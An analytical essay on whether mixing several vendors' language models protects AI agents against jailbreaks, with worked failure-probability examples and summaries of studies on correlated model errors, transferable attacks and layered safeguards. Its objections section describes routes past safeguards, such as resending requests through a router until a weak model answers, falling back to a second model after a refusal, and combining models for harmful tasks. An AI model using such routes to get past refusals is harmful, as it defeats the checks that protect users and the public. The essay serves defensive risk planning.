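A single request to a router reaches only one model. But a user who can send the same request many times may eventually reach every model behind the router, and the jailbreak then succeeds if any one of them is vulnerable.

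A backup model that takes over during an outage keeps the service running unless every vendor is down. Businesses that relied on Claude Fable 5 alone lost it for 19 days in June 2026, while those with another vendor's model ready could carry on. A backup is riskier if the system also calls it when the first model refuses, because a harmful request then gets a second chance. Anthropic also reroutes requests that Fable 5's classifiers block, but to a weaker model of its own.

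A majority vote among models suits decisions with few possible answers, such as whether to approve a payment. It is harder to apply to essays or code, where good answers may all look different.

### Three models that each fail 30% of the time

Suppose that each of three vendors' models is vulnerable to 30% of new jailbreaks. If the failures are independent, so that success on one model does not change the odds on the others, then

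$$P(\text{all three fail}) = 0.3^3 = 2.7\%, \qquad P(\text{at least one fails}) = 1 - 0.7^3 = 65.7\%.$$

Now suppose that 15% of new jailbreaks exploit a weakness that all three models share, and so defeat all three. Each model still fails 30% of the time overall. Its failure rate $q$ on the remaining 85% of jailbreaks therefore has to satisfy

$$0.15 + 0.85\,q = 0.30, \qquad q \approx 17.6\%.$$

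If the models fail independently on those remaining jailbreaks, then

$$P(\text{all three fail}) = 0.15 + 0.85\,q^3 \approx 15.5\%,$$

$$P(\text{at least one fails}) = 0.15 + 0.85\left[1-(1-q)^3\right] \approx 52.5\%.$$

The table shows the same calculation for the other arrangements. Its first column of figures assumes that a jailbreak that works on one copy of a model works on every copy.

| What has to fail | Same model throughout | Different vendors, independent failures | Different vendors, shared cause |
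|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of three | 30% | 65.7% | 52.5% |
| Both of two (a model and its checker) | 30% | 9.0% | 17.6% |
| At least two of three | 30% | 21.6% | 22.0% |
| All three | 30% | 2.7% | 15.5% |
| Average share of agents exposed | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The bottom row is the same in every column. If $X_i$ is 1 when model $i$ fails and 0 when it does not, and each model runs a third of the agents, the average share of exposed agents is

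$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{X_1+X_2+X_3}{3}\right] = \frac{0.3+0.3+0.3}{3} = 30\%,$$

whether or not the failures are connected. Mixing vendors changes only how often the agents all fail together. A business with 300 agents should expect a new jailbreak to expose 90 of them on average. With one vendor, this average comes from a 30% chance of losing all 300 and a 70% chance of losing none. With three vendors whose models fail independently, the business loses at least 100 agents about two-thirds of the time but hardly ever loses all of them.

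The shared cause makes the models' failures overlap. This raises the risk when harm requires every model to fail, but lowers it when one failure is enough, because fewer jailbreaks work on at least one model. The overlap makes almost no difference to a majority vote. Voting helps only modestly here, and it would increase the risk if the models were weak. If three independent models each fail 60% of the time, a majority of them fails 64.8% of the time.

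A business also cannot get around a shared cause of failure by adding vendors. A fourth vendor would cut the chance that every model fails from 2.7% to 0.8% if the failures were independent, but only from 15.5% to 15.1% with the shared cause. It would also raise the chance that at least one model fails, to 76% if the failures were independent and 61% with the shared cause.

The 15% is invented, so it is worth comparing with real jailbreaks. For two models with failure rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* gives the formula

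$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their failures, 0 if they are independent. In the example with the shared cause, $\rho$ is 0.41. The 28 jailbreak methods that Wei and colleagues tried on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 in 2023 give a $\rho$ of 0.46, at the 20% threshold used earlier. The sample is small and old, but it suggests that the example is not far-fetched.

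### Programs written separately

Engineers tested whether separately written programs fail independently long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority output. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They then ran every program on the same million randomly generated tests.

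Of the 27 programs, 23 gave the right output on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Knight and Leveson's reported statistics imply that independent failures would have produced only about 126 such tests. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

The two universities are roughly comparable to two vendors, since their students had different teachers and used different computers and compilers. But in the first analysis, every fault shared by several programs appeared in programs from both universities. One possible explanation Knight and Leveson give is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make the same mistakes there. If the same is true of jailbreaks, some kinds of deception may be hard for every vendor's model to recognise.

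Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of describing it inaccurately. Knight and Leveson had originally concluded only that the technique may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it never works.

They also describe two systems of the time in which one program checked another. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed too much. The crew could still land safely using backup procedures. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, the signals turned red if two programs disagreed. Neither system had to determine which program was right, because each had a safe action to fall back on, just as a chatbot can refuse.

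In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of students. They used five coding tools with models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and others, and 48 of the resulting programs passed an initial screening. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake. Changing the tool helped only a little. When both programs in a pair had faults, they failed on exactly the same tests in 55% of pairs from different tools, compared with 65% of pairs from the same tool.

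Majority votes among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. This large improvement is largely due to one very bad program, which produced more than half of all the failures. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173. No group of three failed on more than 419 tests, close to the total number of shared failures. Voting therefore removed the mistakes that only one program made but left most of those that several made.

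In the same experiment, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Any one of those would have done better alone than the average vote, but it is hard to identify one in advance when every program has already passed the available tests.

Showing that two rare failures are independent is even harder. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that has to be extremely reliable. Suppose that two safeguards each miss one attack in 10,000. If their failures are independent, both will miss the same attack once in 100 million. To confirm that rate with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 300 million attacks without a joint failure. A business that multiplies two small failure rates is relying on an assumption of independence that it cannot check.

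### Errors that language models have in common

Several recent studies have measured how often different models make the same mistakes. Most use exam questions, which are easier to score than jailbreaks.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

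Sharing a vendor increased this agreement by only 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. Accuracy mattered more than vendor on the first leaderboard, where agreement rose by about 5 points when one of the two models was one standard deviation more accurate than average. Two of the best models from competing vendors may therefore make more similar mistakes than two mediocre ones, which is a problem for a business that wants to combine strong models.

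Shared errors also affect setups in which one model checks another. When Kim and colleagues used some models to grade others, each grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. The overrating was greater when the grader and the model came from the same vendor. A checker from another vendor is therefore better, but it will still approve some mistakes.

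Models can all get a question wrong without giving the same wrong answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models tested got wrong. All 37 chose the same wrong answer on only one question. When models give different wrong answers, a majority vote can at least detect a problem, because no answer gets a majority. But a refusal decision has only two options, so models that fail on a harmful request all fail by complying.

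Voting has also had limited success with computer code. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used twelve models to write solutions to 224 problems. Voting among three solutions achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and voting among five achieved 44%. When one model wrote all the solutions, voting achieved less than 30%. With five solutions, average reliability rose from 88% to 91%.

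A more useful guide than the vendor's name may be how differently two models write. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models using file compression. If $C(x)$ is the compressed size of an answer $x$, and $xy$ is the two answers joined together, the distance between answers $x$ and $y$ is

$$\frac{C(xy) - \min\{C(x),\,C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x),\,C(y)\}}.$$

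Answers that share many patterns compress well together, so the distance between them is small. Tieman and Markou then removed the part of the distance that depended only on which characters the answers used, leaving the part that depended on the order of the characters.

On a scale where 0 is the level of shared errors expected by chance and 1 is the maximum, the pairs of models that wrote most alike scored 0.167, and the pairs that wrote most differently scored 0.086. Differences in what the answers meant made almost no difference, with scores of 0.141 and 0.139 at the two ends of the range. Choosing models that write differently might therefore halve the excess of shared errors, but it would not eliminate it. This is a correlation across exam questions, and nobody has shown that the same measure predicts which models will be vulnerable to the same jailbreak.

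### Shared weaknesses to attacks

Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, counted how many different attacks it takes to defeat every model in a group. For eight models, the count can range from 1, if one attack works on all of them, to 8, if each needs its own. The average for eight models from five providers was 5.4.

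The researchers then trained all eight models on answers from another model, DeepSeek-R1, and the count fell to 4.1. Further training on answers from a Claude model lowered it to 3.8. In a group of six models, five of them from Alibaba's Qwen family, the count fell from 3.3 to 1.7 after the same two rounds. In a third group, of ten small models, the count needed to break most of the group fell by 15% while the models' average individual resistance fell by only 5%, so testing one model at a time would have missed most of the change.

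Many open models learn partly from a few leading ones, so a business that switches to another company's model could end up with much the same weaknesses. The counts of attacks needed are upper limits, because the search may have missed attacks that worked on more models. The search also used machine-made attacks, which transfer between models less well than jailbreaks people write by hand, so an attacker with hand-written ones might need fewer.

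*Manifold of Failure* (2026) compares models by which of 625 kinds of prompt make them fail. For each pair of models, it measures overlap as the number of kinds on which both failed, as a share of those on which at least one failed. The overlap was 48% to 55% among three Anthropic models, 53% to 56% between the Anthropic models and models from Meta and Mistral AI, and 69% between Meta's and Mistral AI's models. In this small sample, switching to another vendor did not reduce the overlap.

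In a public contest described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), attacks on AI agents that were designed for one model often worked on others. The organisers warned that different AI systems might fail together. However, the organisers of a later contest, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), point out that participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on the next. This may make the models' weaknesses look more similar than they are.

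*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses the term "monoculture collapse" for the loss of reliability when several agents run on the same or similar models. The risk is highest when the agents run on the same model, but it remains when the models differ, because of the overlaps in training discussed earlier.

### Differences in safeguards and differences in models

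The vendors are not equally vulnerable, although the calculation with three models at 30% assumes they are. FAR.AI's 500 expert-guided jailbreaks show how unequal vulnerability affects a mixture of models. Suppose a business faces one of the 500, chosen at random, and a model fails if the jailbreak is universal on it.

| Where the agents run | Average share exposed | Chance that some are exposed | Chance that all are exposed |
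|---|---|---|---|
| All on Claude Fable 5, or all on GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All on Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% | 46% | 46% |
| All on Grok 4.5 | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| A quarter on each of the four | 31% | 77–100% | 0% |

The mixture is much safer than Grok alone but much less safe than Claude or GPT alone. The zeros apply only to these 500 jailbreaks, and the UK's AI Security Institute has found others that work on GPT-5.6 Sol. Still, the choice of vendor clearly mattered more than the decision to mix. The wide gaps between companies in the poetry study support the same conclusion.

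Most of the difference between vendors probably comes from their safeguards, since Davies found that a model's capability explains little of its resistance to jailbreaks. Changing the safeguards around a single model has had very large effects, as with Anthropic's classifiers for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's repairs to GPT-5.6 Sol. No study has shown an effect that large from replacing one vendor's model with another's of similar capability.

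Two different safeguards may still fail on many of the same requests. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* tested seven safeguards around a small open model, using attackers that adapted their prompts to each one. To measure how much overlap to expect by default, the researchers ran the same attack twice on the unprotected model. The two runs succeeded on many of the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62. None of the 21 pairs of safeguards had a correlation reliably distinguishable from that level, so the experiment could not show that any pair was usefully different. For pairs without the guard model, 71% of the overlap came from some requests being easier to get through than others.

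Even the guard model, which had stopped nearly all of the first set of attacks, let through 19% of a second type that used a thirtieth of the search effort. The combined safeguards also had a wrongful refusal rate of 83%, compared with the 60% expected from testing each one alone. A business that adds a second vendor's model as a checker should expect some increase in wrongful refusals, because harmless requests must now pass both systems.

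A business can also put the same filter in front of every vendor's model. This adds a common cause of failure, because a jailbreak that gets past the filter gets past it for every model, but it can still be the better choice. If a filter stops 90% of jailbreaks, whichever models they would have worked on, every figure in the earlier table falls to a tenth of its value, including the average share of exposed agents, which drops from 30% to 3%. The correlation between the models' failures also goes up, with $\rho$ rising from 0 to 0.28 if the models were independent before. Low correlation is therefore a poor goal in itself, because a business can be safer even when its models' failures are more correlated.

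### Objections and replies

**Attackers can choose the weakest vendor.** Someone who wants instructions for a weapon can try every public chatbot, and a business can't change that by spreading its own work over several vendors. The warning about the weakest models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* concerns this kind of attacker. It applies less when the attacker wants to misuse a particular company's agent, which runs on whatever model the company chose. The company can put its best-protected model in the agent that could do the most damage and use less protected ones for work where a failure would matter little.

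A router offers less protection than this, because an attacker may be able to keep trying until it picks a weak model. The company could assign each account to one model, but an attacker could then open several accounts. Adding an open model creates another problem, because *Security Stress Test* warns that a developer cannot patch copies already in use. A business that runs the model itself would need to put its own filter around it.

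**Models can be misused in combination.** *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) reports that weaker models completed harmful tasks more often in combination with a stronger one than either kind of model did alone. Anyone can already combine models by opening accounts with two companies, but a business that offers several vendors' models through one product makes this more convenient. Each vendor's account monitoring then covers only part of what a user is doing. Only the business has the full record, so it has to do the monitoring that a single vendor would otherwise have done.

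Models that work together can also affect one another. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) studies mixed panels of models in which one member is hostile, to find out when the benefit of diversity justifies giving an attacker another way in. Its ethics statement does not present mixed panels as always safe or useful. If one model's output becomes another's instructions, a single compromised model may be enough to mislead all of them.

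**Different products may share one underlying model.** Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are openly built on the same model, but such connections are not always public. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no published link between the two. A business that bought both might believe it had two independent suppliers.

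Buyers can ask vendors which model a product uses and write the answer into the contract. They can also run the kind of test that Kim and colleagues used, which needs only difficult exam questions. Near-perfect agreement on wrong answers is a strong sign of a common origin. Low agreement is weaker evidence of separate origins, because two products based on the same model could differ in their further training or safeguards.

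### When mixing is worth it

Mixing vendors helps most when a business could cope with losing some of its agents but not all of them. The vendors also need to be about equally well protected. A company that uses agents to answer customers might accept having to switch off a third of them for a week after a jailbreak. In the example, using three vendors reduces the chance of having to switch off all of them from 30% to between 2.7% and 15.5%. The same reasoning applies to outages and government orders, which can make a vendor's models unavailable even if the company's own systems haven't been jailbroken.

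Using several developers' models doesn't reduce the average total harm when each exposed agent adds a similar amount of harm, because the average number of exposed agents stays the same. It also doesn't help against a jailbreak that works on all of the models, or when the supposedly different products run the same model.

Using several vendors' models increases the risk when an attacker needs to compromise only one agent, as when every agent can read the same customer database. In the example, the chance that a new jailbreak compromises at least one agent is 30% with one vendor and between 52.5% and 65.7% with three. Restricting what each agent can access would help far more than changing the models.

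Adding a vendor with a weaker model can also do harm. Suppose that a business runs all its agents on a model that is vulnerable to 5% of jailbreaks, then moves half of them to one that is vulnerable to 30%, and that the two models fail independently. The chance that a given jailbreak works on all the agents falls from 5% to 1.5%, but the average share of agents exposed rises from 5% to 17.5%, and the chance that at least some are exposed rises from 5% to 33.5%. Few businesses would choose this. But expert testers have broken even the best-protected models, so a plan for switching vendors is still useful. The business could keep the weaker model as a backup for outages without using it for everyday work.

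A weaker second vendor is least likely to do harm if its model only checks the first model's answers. If that model can block answers but not write them or take any action, its worst failure is to approve something that would have gone out anyway. A jailbreak written for the first model may not work on the checker, particularly if the checker reads only the answer and never the user's text. But some answers look harmless without the request that led to them, a problem Anthropic had with its own classifiers. The business also pays for a second model, blocks more harmless requests and shares its customers' conversations with another company.
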